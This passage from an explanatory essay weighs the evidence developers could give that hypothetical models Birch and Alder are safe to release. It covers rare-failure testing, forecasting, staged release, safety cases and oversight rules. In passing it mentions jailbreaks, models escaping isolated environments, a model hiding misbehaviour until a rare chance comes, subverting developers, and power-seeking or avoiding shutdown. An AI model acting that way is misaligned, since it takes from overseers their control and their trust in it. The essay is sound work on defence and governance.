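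The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. Birch's annual risk is higher when its safeguards fail, but its developer can fix them. If the developer discovered the jailbreak after release and fixed it within a week, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.05, although attackers would keep whatever they had already learned. Alder's expected 0.4 attacks a year would continue for as long as people used it for this purpose, adding up to 4 over ten years.

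### Why testing can't rule out rare failures

Birch might behave well in every test and still fail once in 100 million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day.

Suppose Birch's developer runs a million representative requests without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound when a test finds no failures, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 3 in a million. If Birch then handles a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious failures a day. To show with the same confidence that Birch will average less than one serious failure a year at that volume, the developer would need more than a trillion test requests without a serious failure, and someone or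 something would have to check every answer.

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. A short calculation shows the difficulty. If a developer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, then after n clean requests:

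chance that the next m requests are also clean ≈ n / (n + m)

After a million requests without a failure, the chance of getting through another million is about even, and the chance of getting through a billion is about 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that nothing was known about the failure rate before testing. That is pessimistic, because engineers usually have other reasons to expect few failures, such as the way they built the system. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence with testing would help, but not enough to establish extremely low failure rates.

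### What forecasting adds

A test that records only whether a harmful answer appeared throws away useful information. If one query produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion, a single try at each will probably show nothing wrong with either. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each query. They found that the highest probabilities tended to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increased:

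−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. The constants C and k describe the pattern, which the researchers estimated from the ten riskiest queries in a test.

Suppose that in a test, one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries moved the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the logarithm will be −2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about −1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst query among 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 49 tries, even though a test that asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

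Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across the wider set of misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. It did similarly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model may act differently from how it answers such questions.

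The forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. For Birch, one day's use is 1,000 times the million test requests, and a year's use is 365 times that. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. But attackers change their approach when something fails, and a model waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave might give no sign of it in ordinary queries.

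This method suits Birch better than Alder. Birch's developer controls which version people use, while anyone who fine-tunes Alder creates a new model with different probabilities.

### Staged release and monitoring

Birch's developer can also gather evidence by releasing the model in stages, first to its own staff, then to vetted customers and then more widely. The steps should be gradual because, under the pessimistic assumption in the formula for clean requests, a stage that doubles total use has about an even chance of passing without a failure, while one that multiplies it by ten has only about a 10 per cent chance.

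Each stage is informative only if someone would notice a failure. If vetted customers make 10 million requests and monitoring catches 80 per cent of serious failures, a stage with no detected failures puts the rate of serious failures below about 1 in 2.7 million. That would still allow about 375 serious failures a day after a full release. So the developer also needs to limit the harm each failure can do, for example by restricting the model's access to other systems, and to be able to pause the service quickly.

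A staged release works best when small failures come before large ones. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, a small first stage makes it less likely to happen early but no less severe. For such dangers, the developer needs good evidence before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a model moves from research in isolated environments to use by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review before each move. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways to escape the isolated environments. As more people get access to a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

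Alder's developer can use part of this approach by offering the model through a service for a few months before publishing the weights. The developer would learn how Alder behaves in ordinary use and might see some attempts at misuse, but it wouldn't learn what attackers could do by retraining the model, which is the main uncertainty about Alder.

### What companies and lawmakers require

Some current proposals and rules would require developers to provide this kind of evidence, while others mostly require them to publish whatever evidence they have decided to collect.

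| Proposal or rule | Evidence required | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines (September 2026) | A structured account of alignment training, containment and monitoring | Several senior managers, each with a veto | Company guidelines, covering reinforcement learning only |
| OpenAI's stage reviews (November 2026) | Evidence that a model's protections are sufficient for its capabilities and access | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a board committee may oversee them | Company practice, from training to release |
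| Amodei's five principles (November 2026) | Risk assessments, test results, and safety improvements to match growing capability | Government agencies or testers they license, and embedded evaluators | Proposal for legislation |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Risk management practices and the evidence behind them | State bodies | Law |
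| Illinois's similar framework | Disclosures like California's | Auditors, from 2028 | Law |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closest to calling for a safety case in the engineer's sense. OpenAI believes developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity and for limits on how often a model recognises tests, with training blocked if a model exceeds them.

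The guidelines give managers some reason to take the safety case seriously. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the people who run the training would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company's commercial interests affect them all.

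In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that government agencies or organisations they license would run mandatory tests. One way to slow development would be to block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

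Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, links Anthropic's six-week delay to the model's public release, but the Associated Press report makes clear that the delay applies to pretraining. Only the company's separate pause in general releases is an example of a release held up by weak evidence about safeguards.

The White House accord adds an external auditor, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls and a board committee as well as the auditor.

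*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can check their claims. How well this works depends largely on how detailed California requires the disclosures to be. The state also needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

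Most of these measures concern models like Birch. Alder could fall outside SB 53 if its training compute was below the law's threshold, and outside OpenAI's guidelines because it isn't a frontier model. This focus makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it means Alder's developer may never have to show anyone what a fine-tuned version can do.

### Who should check the case

People who write a safety case tend to look for reasons why a system is safe. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. The developer would argue that Birch is safe, a separate team of experts would argue that it isn't, and a regulator would hear both sides and decide. Auditors would then keep checking whether the safety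 case still held, and approval would be withdrawn if it didn't.

An auditor usually starts from what a developer has written. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and may find what the developer left out. Anthropic has brought in evaluators including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims about OpenAI's models:

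- Training didn't reward the models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Birch's developer would have to establish much the same claims. These claims can be false in specific ways, which Apollo can look for.

The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

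Access doesn't give evaluators any power to stop a release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would happen after a bad result. He thinks a company could satisfy the requirements on paper if it wanted to, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another for its own policy. Amodei proposes that companies that comply with AI safety laws should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness, which would at least make a purely formal safety case less valuable.

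Outsiders often can't check even simple facts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so there is some outside evidence for the delay. But the filing doesn't help anyone judge whether the safety work done during that time is sufficient.

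Shared standards would give reviewers a firmer basis for their decisions. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially for dangers that arise during development. AISI wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

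### Absolute and comparative standards

Reviewers also need to know how much risk is acceptable. An absolute standard requires a model's own risk to stay below a limit, while a comparative standard requires only that the model add little to the risk from models people can already use.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes calls for companies to replace loosely worded capability levels with precise limits on absolute risk. The British government has recommended thresholds clear enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Clymer and colleagues add that the limit should be lower for worse outcomes, as it is in aviation. But these risks are so hard to estimate that a precise limit could make a rough guess seem more accurate than it is.

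A limit on the risk from each model doesn't limit the total risk. If twenty developers each released a model that just met a limit of 0.1 additional attacks a year, the expected total would be two additional attacks a year.

Comparing a model with those already available is easier than estimating its absolute risk, but it can make a very harmful model seem acceptable to release. Suppose outsiders have shown that a fine-tuned Alder would lead to 0.4 additional attacks a year, and that a similar open model is already available. Alder's marginal risk might then be close to zero, even though its absolute risk is four times the limit. But if the existing model is a good enough substitute for attackers, it probably is for most honest users too. If Alder's developer counts the alternative when estimating the harm, it should in fairness also count it when estimating the benefit.

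A reasonable compromise is to require an absolute standard for the worst outcomes and to use comparisons for the rest, or for deciding which models to examine first. A developer that relies on a comparison should still publish its estimate of the absolute risk, so that others can see when small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding a useful model can also cause harm. Suppose Birch would help defenders find software flaws and so prevent one serious attack a year, as severe as those Birch makes possible. With the jailbreak in place, Birch would lead to 2.5 additional attacks a year. Delaying release by two months to fix the filters would avoid about 0.42 attacks but fail to prevent about 0.17, so the delay is justified. After the fix, Birch would lead to only 0.05 additional attacks a year, and each further month of delay would allow about 20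 times as many attacks as it avoids.

A developer might reasonably refuse this kind of trade for the most severe harms. A pandemic would harm people who had no say in the release and got little from the model, and no number of repaired software flaws would compensate them.

Waiting is useful only if something changes in the meantime. If Alder's developer publishes the same weights a year later, it has only postponed the harm. It could instead train a version with less specialist knowledge and have outsiders try to restore that knowledge, or offer Alder only through a service. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so the delay affected them little. The delay also gave OpenAI, which hoped to train the same base model further, time to correct the behaviour that had worried it.

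A developer that holds a model back should say what result would justify releasing it. Assuming 1,000 attempts a year and 5 percentage points of added success, Birch meets the limit of 0.1 attacks a year if fewer than 0.2 per cent of attempts get past its filters. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require skilled outsiders to make about 1,500 representative attempts on the final version, with every attempt failing.
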